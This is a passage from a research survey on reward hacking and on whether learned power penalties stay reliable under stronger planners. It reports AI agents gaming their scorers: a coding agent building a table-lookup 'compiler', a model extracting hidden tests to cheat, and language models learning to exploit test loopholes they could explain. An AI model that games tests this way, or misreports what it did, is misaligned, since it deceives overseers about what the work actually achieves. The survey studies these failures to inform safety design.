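*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) varied both the model and the amount of search. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked a single feature. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query. The paper uses the difference between the pass rates on the visible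 and hidden tests to measure reward hacking.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that did better on MMLU, a general exam for language models, passed more of the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates. Even the strongest models had some gap. Longer searches didn't reliably help, since the typical gap stayed above zero however long the agents kept revising their code, and the worst gaps often grew. Greater capability and longer search can therefore affect the gap differently on the same tasks.

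The gap measures exploitation only loosely. Some agents exploited the tests blatantly. One, for example, wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Others wrote features that worked separately but failed together, which a weak programmer could do by accident. The smaller gaps may therefore show mainly that stronger models are better programmers. Whether the exploitation is deliberate matters less for a power penalty, which an agent can exploit by accident.

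### Evidence that capability makes exploitation worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on misspecified proxy rewards. They varied the size of the model, the length of training, how finely the agent could control its actions and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, and the true reward dropped sharply. Tests on agents just below such a threshold would give designers little warning of the drop.

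In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide more recent evidence of a threshold. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to train language models on programming-contest problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counted as equal to any expected answer. They measured the true score with a complete test suite and did not use it in training.

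Beigi and colleagues counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones. They also showed each model a fixed set of hacks and asked about them. The last column of the table gives the share of these hacks for which the model clearly assessed whether the solution was correct, predicted how it would do on a limited test and explained the loophole.

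| Parameters | Hack rate after training | Hacks the model could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

Three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep but steady rise. All the models had the same training budget, so the smallest might have hacked more with longer training. Instruction tuning may also explain part of the difference between the two larger models. The 7-billion-parameter figures match those that Beigi and colleagues give elsewhere for a model without instruction tuning, while the 14-billion-parameter figures match those for a model with it. Instruction tuning alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's figure in the last column from 62% to 74%.

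Evidence from frontier models suggests a link between capability and exploitation, but it is harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

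METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and, according to The Decoder, about 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, since only five of its 228 tasks are that long.

This result doesn't show that capability caused the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the lower estimate as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, an earlier model from Anthropic. If METR ran both models with the same software, it detected less cheating by Claude Opus 4.6 at about the same measured ability. But the lower estimate counts every detected cheat as a failure, even on tasks the model could have solved honestly, so it may understate what GPT-5.6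 Sol can do. It is hard to judge whether capability leads to cheating when measured capability depends so much on how evaluators score the cheating. SpecBench avoids this problem by measuring capability with a separate exam.

### Evidence that capability makes little difference or helps

In the most direct test on a learned scorer, model size had almost no effect on exploitation. Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from the optimization. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

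The larger model had a lower KL divergence than the smaller one after the same number of reinforcement learning steps, although Gao and colleagues had thought it might over-optimize sooner. They suggest that extra size may only have helped the model imitate the human-written answers it trained on before optimization began. If so, it would start from better answers without putting more pressure on the reward model.

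They caution that they tried only two model sizes. The larger was five times the size of the smaller. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, a similar increase, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, raised the hack rate sixfold, so the size of the increase can't explain why the two results differ.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of gridworlds. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, but it earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can earn reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the agent is punished for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. In both, a hidden reward that the agent never receives measures whether it behaves as intended.

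| Environment | Parameters | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7 billion | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race | 14 billion | about 22 | about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |

An agent that completed laps in Boat Race would have earned a hidden reward of about 50. Doubling the model's size made no difference in Boat Race. In Absent Supervisor, doubling the size improved the hidden reward by about 15 but left the gap at about 15, although Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrowing. They stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs in both environments before training converged, so longer training might have changed these figures.

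Çağatan and Zhao also tested much larger models without training them on the gridworlds. In Boat Race, they compared two versions of Qwen3, each with 235 billion parameters. The version trained to reason at length completed laps and earned a hidden reward of 48.4, while the ordinary version earned −9.1. Telling the ordinary version to complete laps raised its hidden reward to 22.0, so misunderstanding the task explained only part of the difference. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, got stuck in a loop between two squares in at least one episode and averaged 12.7. Its hidden reward rose to 21.2 when it could use more computation on each step.

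Elsewhere, larger models did somewhat better. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

In that paper, larger models hacked the reward less often, and a better-designed reward reduced hacking further. The largest model with the better reward still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. With a weaker reward design, the reward signal pointed the wrong way at every model size.

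*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, shows no significant trend in reward hacking over time across all the models it covers. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, more capable ones hacked less. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often on problems with ambiguous instructions, but the benchmark has only nine of these, compared with 145 unambiguous ones.

### Whether an honest solution is within reach

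One possible reason for the disagreement is that capability helps an agent find both honest solutions and exploits, and the balance depends on the task. In an invented example, an agent uses an exploit only if it can't find an honest solution. A weaker agent finds an exploit 10% of the time and a stronger one 40% of the time, whether or not they can solve the task honestly.

| Task | Agent | Finds an honest solution | Uses an exploit |
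|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weaker | 50% | 5% |
| Easy | Stronger | 95% | 2% |
| Hard | Weaker | 5% | 9.5% |
| Hard | Stronger | 20% | 32% |

The stronger agent exploits the scorer less on easy tasks and more on hard ones, even though its preferences stay the same. Greater capability can therefore appear to reduce exploitation or increase it, depending on how hard the benchmark's tasks are.

Two results fit this pattern. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests five language models in text-based games with built-in opportunities to cheat. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. In SpecBench, the 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

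*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on data-processing and programming tasks that offered shortcuts as well as honest solutions. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses exploits only while honest solutions remain manageable.

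With a power penalty, the equivalent of an honest solution is a plan that does the task well without gaining much power. Suppose a more capable planner finds plan F, with a task value of 9 and a correctly estimated penalty of 1. F's proxy score of 8 beats C's 7, so the planner would no longer choose C. It would still prefer D, which scores 9 because the estimator detects none of its power. For a very ambitious task, a plan like F might not exist.

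Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 14-billion-parameter model that Beigi and colleagues trained ended up exploiting the incomplete tests on many problems that it had probably been able to solve. About 100 steps into training, it solved up to 49% of problems correctly. That share later fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%.

### Training against the scorer

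Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to prefer exploits even when it could solve the task. Thaman compared two models with the same architecture and initial training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6%. The later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but the models' size can't explain the difference.

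The gridworld experiments compare the same models before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the models did badly on both the observed and the hidden reward, and the gap between the two appeared only later. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models were competent enough to find a nearby source of reward quickly, and that training then reinforced this behaviour before the models tried anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this outcome in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. Greater competence could therefore make an agent settle on an exploit sooner.

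But Gao and colleagues also trained their models against the scorer, and the larger model didn't exploit it more. The type of flaw may matter. Beigi and colleagues left specific loopholes in their tests, which a model needed enough programming skill to use. A reward model's errors may be spread across many kinds of answer, so that a small language model can end up exploiting them without understanding them. If so, extra capability would matter most for flaws that take skill to exploit.

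Some flaws in a power estimator would probably take skill to exploit. Any agent might benefit by chance if the estimator underestimated the power gained from a slightly larger budget, but only a capable agent could benefit if it missed the power gained by building a second agent.

### What the agent learns about its scorer

An agent can also exploit a scorer more effectively if it has information about how the scorer works. In one of Thaman's examples, OpenAI's o3 had to retrieve certain records from a large log file, which would normally take about eight steps. It found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. Removing access to such files and tightening the environment in other ways reduced exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points (about 88% in relative terms) without lowering the models' task completion rate.

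An agent that trains against a scorer for long enough may learn to exploit it even if the scorer's workings are hidden. Beigi and colleagues never told their models about the tests or the loopholes. At about step 27 of training, the 14-billion-parameter model began to assess whether solutions were correct. It began to predict what the tests would accept at about step 47, to explain loopholes at about step 103, and to hack frequently at about step 164. When asked about hacks at step 40, it argued in 82% of cases that the solution was correct. By step 200, it acknowledged in 74% of cases that the solution was wrong.

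They then changed the reward partway through training, again without telling the model. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model shifted to the remaining one, which accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks. When they switched to the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain about as many hacks as before. After they switched back to the incomplete tests, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to develop the first time.

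The same thing could happen to an agent trained on a learned power penalty, since it can learn from its reward which gains in power the estimator misses. Good behaviour under an accurate penalty would then be weak evidence of good behaviour under a less accurate one. However, Beigi and colleagues studied only programming tasks with a few known loopholes. An agent might take much longer to work out which plans a power estimator gets wrong, because the estimate is only one part of its total reward, whereas a program either passes a test or fails it.

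### Agents that misunderstand power

Of these scorers, Gao and colleagues' reward models are the most similar to a power estimator, because they are neural networks trained to predict a quantity. Gao and colleagues' result is some evidence that larger planners don't necessarily exploit ordinary estimation errors more. It is much weaker evidence about errors that only a capable agent could find. Test suites provide better evidence about those, but their loopholes are often easier to identify than a neural network's errors would be.

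Most of these studies also keep the scorer fixed while the agent improves, so they can't show whether an agent with a better world model would also estimate power more accurately, as the case for learned penalties assumes. They don't record how much power an agent gains either.

One gridworld that Çağatan and Zhao tested does involve power. In Safe Interruptibility, the agent may be shut down on its way to a goal, and the hidden reward measures whether it avoids interfering with the shutdown. The reasoning version of Qwen3 earned a hidden reward of 41.3, close to the maximum, but it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, when it was shut down, concluded that it had picked up the object. A more capable agent that understood the tile might have tried to avoid it, so safe behaviour in one agent may be little evidence of how a more capable one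 would behave.

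## Gradient-based optimization and longer planning horizons

A planner that compares more plans, or an agent that proposes better ones, still learns about a scorer mainly from the scores the scorer returns. A planner with gradient access can also calculate which small change to a plan would raise the score fastest.

In an invented example, a plan consists of 1,000 numbers, and the planner can move each one up or down by 0.01. These changes don't affect the true penalty, but small errors in the estimator make the estimated penalty change by 0.5 per unit of each number, rising with some numbers and falling with others. Moving all the numbers in random directions typically changes the estimate by about 0.16, and the best of a million random attempts lowers it by only about 0.8. The gradient shows which way to move each number to lower the estimate, so a single step lowers it by 5. A random attempt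 would match this only by getting all 1,000 directions right. With only ten numbers, a few thousand random attempts would almost certainly do as well as the gradient.

The gradient is as good at finding real reductions in the penalty as it is at finding errors in the estimate. Errors become a problem when real reductions would interfere with the task, because the planner can then exploit them to lower the estimate with less loss of task performance.

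### Policies trained through a cost critic

The closest parallel to a learned power penalty is safe reinforcement learning. The environment reports a cost as well as a reward, for instance 1 for every step on which a robot exceeds a speed limit. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost below a limit d. One neural network, the cost critic, predicts the future cost Q_c of taking an action, and another predicts the future reward Q_r. Many methods train the policy to maximize

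Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − d)

which has the same form as a task reward minus a power penalty. At each training step, the policy proposes an action, and the algorithm calculates how a small change to that action would alter both predictions. It then adjusts the policy to produce the better-scoring action. The calculation uses only the critics, so a real fall in cost and a fall in the estimate look the same.

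The optimizer's curse applies to costs too, so errors that average out to zero still cause underestimation. If each estimate is the true cost plus an error ε with mean zero, then

E[min_a (Q_c(s, a) + ε_a)] ≤ min_a Q_c(s, a)

The lowest estimate can't exceed the estimate for any particular action, so on average it can't exceed the true cost of any action, including the one with the lowest true cost.

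Critics usually learn by temporal-difference learning, which spreads errors from later states to earlier ones. The algorithm moves the current estimate towards the cost it has just observed plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next state, rather than waiting to observe the total cost. Training has pushed the policy towards actions with low estimates, so the estimate for the next state tends to be too low, and the update passes part of that error to the current estimate. With γ = 0.9, an estimate that is 5 too low makes the estimate one step earlier 4.5 too low, and the one before that about 4 too low.

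The copying works differently in AUP. The Q-function of an auxiliary reward represents the best the agent could do, so its updates use the highest estimate for the next state. This tends to make attainable utilities too high. The penalty is a difference between two such values, so these errors can shrink or enlarge it. But the agent may also learn a Q-function for the penalized reward. If the penalty for one step is too low, that Q-function becomes too high for the step and for the states leading up to it, and the agent learns to head for that step from far away.

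### Measured underestimation and the price of correcting it

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the error in the cost estimates of SAC-Lag, a common method that reuses data from earlier versions of its policy. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks where they plot this comparison, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent did poorly at staying within the cost limit.

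Part of the damage comes from how SAC-Lag sets λ. It raises λ when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the estimate is below. If the limit is 25, the true cost 30 and the estimate 20, λ falls even though the agent is breaking its limit. A power penalty with a fixed λ wouldn't have this problem, so these experiments may overstate the damage in that case. They would be more relevant if designers adjusted λ to keep the agent's estimated power below a ceiling.

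Wu and colleagues correct the bias by training several cost critics with different random initial weights and adding k times the standard deviation of their estimates to the average. The policy therefore has less to gain from actions on which the critics disagree. Without the added term (k = 0), the agent broke its limits much more often, and on two robot navigation tasks it never settled on a policy that stayed within them. Higher values of k generally lowered the cost, but values that were too high also limited the reward.

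A cautious method can still earn high reward. The full method, CAL, also changes the objective to make training more stable near the limit. Wu and colleagues tested it on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the policy had to maximize total payments while meeting each advertiser's target for return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of any rival method. Its violation rate was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the others.

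Critics can underestimate costs even when they don't reuse old data. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) examined two methods that learn only from their current policy's data. They calculated true costs from 1,000 episodes and found that the critics consistently underestimated them in several environments.

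Their correction, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent recently visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. They tested it on four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and six training runs per method. MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training on the speed-limit tasks and greatly reduced violations on the navigation tasks. It usually got about as much reward as the other methods, although on one speed-limit task another method got more reward by exceeding the cost limit.

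Gao, Ding and colleagues also tried replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. This lowered the reward, and the agent broke its limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. Raising the estimated cost uniformly is therefore no substitute for raising it in the dangerous states. The same probably applies to power penalties, but MICE learns which states are dangerous because the environment returns a cost there, and an agent receives no such signal when it gains power.

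Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) introduce COX-Q in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. Its critics predict a distribution of future costs, and the method can discard the lowest predictions to counter underestimation. It also limits how far the agent explores when exploration looks costly. They tested it on four robots with a speed limit (cost limit 5), five navigation tasks (cost limit 10) and three driving scenarios (cost limit 0.01). The table shows collisions in 2,000 test drives per scenario, with drives that ran out of time in brackets. ORAC is an earlier exploration method, which they gave the same kind of critics as COX-Q.

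| Scenario | SAC-Lag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 (2) | 186 (1) | 97 (887) | 99 (0) |
| Intersection | 33 (0) | 23 (1) | 18 (12) | 12 (0) |
| T-junction | 55 (0) | 36 (17) | 28 (86) | 21 (5) |

COX-Q had at most about half as many collisions as SAC-Lag, and hardly any of its drives timed out. ORAC was almost as safe, but it failed to finish 44% of the overtaking drives. ORAC and COX-Q used similar critics, so ORAC's excessive caution probably came from how it explored. Each method had only one training run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. During training, COX-Q had more collisions and off-road events than CAL in all three scenarios.

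The navigation results may be more relevant to power, because the agent rarely incurred a cost on these tasks, and large gains in power would probably be rare in training too. Early in training, the critic underestimated costs and the agent exceeded its limits. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, rather than the way the agent explores, is the main bottleneck when costs are rare. They also had to stop discarding predictions on these tasks, because discarding too many can slow learning.

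COX-Q's bias on these tasks shrank towards zero as training continued. When an agent acts on an underestimated cost, it soon experiences the real cost, and the critic can learn from it. There might be little evidence to correct an underestimated power gain, because the agent may never use the new power for any of the auxiliary goals.

### Gradient and sampling planners in learned world models

The agents above use gradients to train a policy. An agent can also use gradients to plan if it has a world model, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A gradient planner starts with a random sequence of actions, predicts its outcome with the world model, and repeatedly adjusts all the actions to bring the predicted outcome closer to a goal. The cross-entropy method (CEM) plans without gradients. It samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps the best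 ones, fits a distribution to them, samples new sequences from that distribution, and repeats.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared a gradient planner with CEM using the same world model, DINO-WM, which makes predictions from images. On 50 problems in a simulated maze, they measured how far from the goal each plan actually ended and subtracted the distance the model predicted. With the gradient planner, the predicted distance fell but the real one did not, so the gap kept growing. With CEM, both distances fell and there was practically no gap.

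The gradient planner also succeeded less often, even though both planners could observe the real state and replan along the way.

| Task | Gradient planner | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68% | 92% |
| Two rooms joined by a door | 80% | 82% |
| Pushing a block | 76% | 92% |
| Moving a robot arm | 42% | 66% |

Agrawal and colleagues suggest two causes. Gradient steps can move a plan into states unlike the training data, and ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so it doesn't ensure that the model's gradients are reliable. Fine-tuning the model on small adversarial changes to its inputs let the gradient planner match or beat CEM on all four tasks.

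Gradients also help when a plan involves many numbers. In a task where each action used 48 numbers to specify the movements of a human body, CEM did worse than the gradient planner over the longest horizon, even without the fine-tuning. As in the example with 1,000 numbers, random sampling becomes inefficient at finding both real improvements and errors.

CEM can also exploit errors. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran it for a fixed number of rounds without replanning and executed its current plan after every round. On 148 problems in the two-room environment with DINO-WM, 56% of the plans worked after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted outcome kept improving. Trying three times as many sequences in each round made no significant difference.

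They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, some of which used MPPI, another sampling planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. CEM with DINO-WM lost none of its solved problems in a maze, which fits Agrawal and colleagues' maze comparison. That comparison therefore suggests that a gradient planner can exploit errors that CEM doesn't, but it doesn't show that CEM is safe on other tasks.

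In the two-room environment, Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a mistake in the training data. The stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, and the model learned to underestimate how far each action would move it. After the model was fine-tuned on corrected positions, CEM later lost 5% of the problems it had solved, down from 52%. The original model's error on held-out data had looked normal, so ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the problem.

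In their measurements, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans was real at round 10, but only 44% was real at round 20. By then the remaining candidates resembled each other, and model errors accounted for most of the differences between their scores. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) points out that such errors affect which candidates CEM keeps and therefore where it samples next. CEM can thus drift towards an error over several rounds, which best-of-n can't do because it draws all its candidates from the same distribution.

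Keeping the search close to familiar behaviour reduces the problem. Because implausible actions lead to exploitable prediction errors, the robot planner in *Back on Track* (2026) samples corrections around the action its existing policy would take. The paper reports that this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. Tian and colleagues found that restricting actions to the range in the training data lowered CEM's losses in the two-room environment only from 52% to 37%. The restriction made no difference on a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted incorrectly.

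Frequent replanning can hide these failures. With a standard procedure that stops each search after 10 rounds and allows a second plan, CEM succeeded on 88% of the two-room problems. But replanning would do less to reverse a gain in power. AUP compares each action with doing nothing from the current state, so once a plan with an underestimated penalty has succeeded, the agent incurs no further penalty for keeping its new power. AUP could even penalize the agent for giving the power up, because it also counts losses of ability.

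### More plans and larger accumulated errors

A longer planning horizon strengthens a planner by multiplying the number of possible plans and by giving each plan more steps at which the estimated power penalty can be wrong. These two effects are easy to confuse.

With four actions to choose from at each step, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible five-step plans and about a million ten-step plans. A planner that compares every ten-step plan, rather than every five-step plan, would therefore be almost certain to find a blind spot that affects one plan in 10,000. A planner that always samples 9,000 sequences compares the same number of plans when its horizon doubles, but they cover a smaller share of the possible plans.

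The other effect needs no extra plans. If an estimate is off by δ at every step, always in the same direction, the total discounted error is

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

which is 10δ at γ = 0.9 and 100δ at γ = 0.99. If the errors were independent and had mean zero and standard deviation δ, they would partly cancel. The total would then have a standard deviation of δ/√(1 − γ²), or about 2.3δ and 7.1δ for the same values of γ. But a planner that picks the plan with the lowest estimated penalty favours plans whose errors all point the same way, so strong selection moves the total towards the larger figures.

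Mathematical guarantees weaken even faster. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, consider an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and stays close to the policy that collected it. If the KL divergence between the two policies is at most ε in every state, in both directions, the agent's total cost can exceed the original policy's by at most

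(c + γA)√(2ε)/(1 − γ)²

where c is the highest possible cost of one step and A measures how much the two policies' actions differ in predicted cost. Since no policy can have a total cost above c/(1 − γ), this bound is useful only when it is smaller than that. Even if A is zero, ε must be below 0.005 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.00005 at γ = 0.99. The worst-case bound on violations for MICE contains the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)². These are worst cases, and an actual agent might do far better.

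*HaM-World* (2026) kept a trained world model fixed and varied only how many steps ahead CEM planned on four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. Planning 20 steps ahead instead of the original 6 reduced reward by 8.8% to 85.8% on three tasks and increased it on the fourth. The paper attributes the drops to accumulating prediction error, but CEM may also have searched longer plans less thoroughly because they contain more actions. The experiment therefore supports limiting the horizon, but doesn't show how much of the drop came from exploiting the model's errors.

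### When a shorter horizon gives a better plan

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* why a planner with an inaccurate model can do better by looking less far ahead, even if its designers care about the distant future. They treat a shorter horizon as a way to limit the complexity of the set of possible policies, much as a statistician might fit a straight line instead of a flexible curve to a small sample.

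With γ = 0, a planner that knows the rewards takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and errors in predicting later states can't change its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some model that the data might produce, so errors in the model have more chances to make a bad policy look best. A longer horizon also captures more of the rewards that matter, so the best horizon balances the two effects and gets longer as the model becomes more accurate.

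Suppose option A gives a reward of 2 immediately and then 1 per step forever, while option B gives nothing at first and then 1 per step forever. A is better by 2, but the model overestimates B's later rewards as 1.05 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this error adds 0.45 to B's estimated value, so the planner still chooses A. With γ = 0.99, the error adds 4.95, so the planner chooses B.

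Suppose that B's true reward is 1.05 per step, and the designers discount future rewards with γ = 0.99. B is then better by 2.95, but the planner with γ = 0.9 misses this gain. A shorter horizon therefore reduces the influence of small persistent gains as well as small persistent errors. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) study the loss from short-horizon planning when the model is accurate, and show how properties of the rewards and the environment limit it.

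Shortening the planner's horizon would probably make a power penalty safer. Many kinds of power take a long time to produce benefits, so a planner that gives little weight to the distant future has less reason to acquire them. Such a planner would also be less useful for long tasks. The result doesn't show that designers should shorten the estimator's horizon.

### Slow gains in power

An estimator with too short a horizon misses power that takes time to arrive. Suppose an action lets the agent earn 1 more auxiliary reward on every step, forever, starting 50 steps later. The action raises attainable utility by about 60 at γ = 0.99, but by only about 0.05 at γ = 0.9. AUP's scaling term doesn't remove the difference. Relative to a reward of 1 on every step, the gain is still about 60% at γ = 0.99 and 0.5% at γ = 0.9.

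If the process continues without further action, the agent may never incur a larger penalty. By the time the power is close enough for the estimator to detect, the agent would gain it even by doing nothing, so the difference between acting and not acting is small. A planner can benefit from this without any estimation error, because the Q-values are all correct for γ = 0.9.

The risk is greatest when the planner looks further ahead than the estimator. Suppose the same process also adds 1 per step to the task reward. A planner with γ = 0.99 values this at about 60, while an estimator with γ = 0.9 estimates the penalty at about 0.05. Without the scaling term, λ would have to be about 1,200 to deter the agent. With that λ, even a harmless action that raised attainable utility by 1 would incur a penalty of 1,200, so the agent would do almost nothing. If the planner also used γ = 0.9, it would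 value the process at only 0.05, and a λ slightly above 1 would be enough.

Safe reinforcement learning has a similar problem with dangers that develop slowly. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) defines a potentially unsafe state as one that is safe now but will inevitably become unsafe, like a car travelling too fast to stop before a wall. A critic that looks only a step or two ahead would rate such a state as safe. The paper assumes that the violation follows within a fixed number of steps, so a planner that looks that far ahead can avoid these states. This is reasonable for a car, but designers may have no comparable limit on how long an agent's investments, copies or alliances could take to give it power.

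Lengthening the estimator's horizon to match the planner's would give its errors more steps over which to accumulate. Turner and colleagues found that AUP performed worse as γ approached 1, even in small gridworlds with tables of Q-values. An alternative is to vary the horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes a planner that plans fewer steps ahead in states where its model's accumulated error is large. This made policy learning more efficient in its experiments. Applied to a power estimator, the same rule would shorten the horizon in the least familiar states, where a slow gain in power would already be hardest to recognize.

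## Whether estimates improve where the planner pushes

The case for learned penalties depends on the estimator becoming more accurate about the plans a stronger planner would choose. The experiments closest to this question, from 2020, trained agents on a learned AUP penalty in SafeLife, using networks far smaller than today's.

### AUP with a frozen estimator

SafeLife levels are grids of living and dead cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent earns reward for a task such as creating gray cells in marked areas, and destroying green cells along the way does not change its reward. Turner and colleagues measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted.

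Each agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Then, for a million steps, a second network learned the Q-function of that reward. Turner and colleagues froze this estimator and trained the agent on the penalized reward, usually for another 3.9 million steps. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

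| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creating gray cells, easier levels | 27.8% | higher |
| Creating gray cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Creating gray cells, with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The estimator remained useful even though the policy trained against it for almost four times as long as the estimator had trained. We would expect smaller benefits if policies quickly learned to exploit any fixed estimator. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because when Turner and colleagues compared different settings on the easier levels, the default settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 27.8%.

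Some of Turner and colleagues' results suggest that a worse estimator gives less protection. In some runs the network compressed observations into as many as 64 numbers instead of one, which made the auxiliary rewards harder to learn and mostly led to more side effects. They presume the Q-functions were poorly learned in these runs, but they didn't compare the estimates with true attainable utilities. Side effects also tended to increase as the agents trained on more levels. But even when every episode used a new level, one version of AUP showed potential to reduce side effects considerably without reducing reward.

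Turner and colleagues did not vary the planner's strength. They trained every penalized agent with the same algorithm, and none of the agents searched through plans before acting. The penalty weight λ also rose a hundredfold while each policy trained, so any change in side effects during training could come from the harsher penalty or from longer optimization.

The experiments also measured damage to green cells rather than power. Destroying a pattern usually reduces what an agent can attain, so the results mainly show that the estimator detected losses of ability. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a thesis that includes this work, presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and doesn't claim that it reliably prevents power-seeking.

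### Estimators that learn alongside the agent

A frozen estimator can't learn from the plans the agent later discovers. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) instead trained the estimator while the agent explored. Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. In its main version, the agent gets full credit if it remains as able to complete them as it would have been after doing nothing. The method neither rewards nor penalizes becoming more able than that, so it wouldn't discourage the agent from gaining power.

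The experiments are still informative because they compare exact values with learned ones. The learned version used a single network, trained on states the agent had visited, to estimate how easily the agent could reach any given goal state. The table gives the average number per episode of side effects such as breaking a vase or pushing a box into a corner.

| Environment | No auxiliary reward | Exact values | Learned values |
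|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | ran out of memory | 1.04 |

Exact values eliminated side effects wherever Krakovna and colleagues could compute them. With learned values, 12% of side effects remained in the vase environment and 35% in the largest one. Since exact values worked, these remaining side effects don't come from a flaw in the definition. Training on the agent's own experience was therefore not enough to make the estimates reliable.

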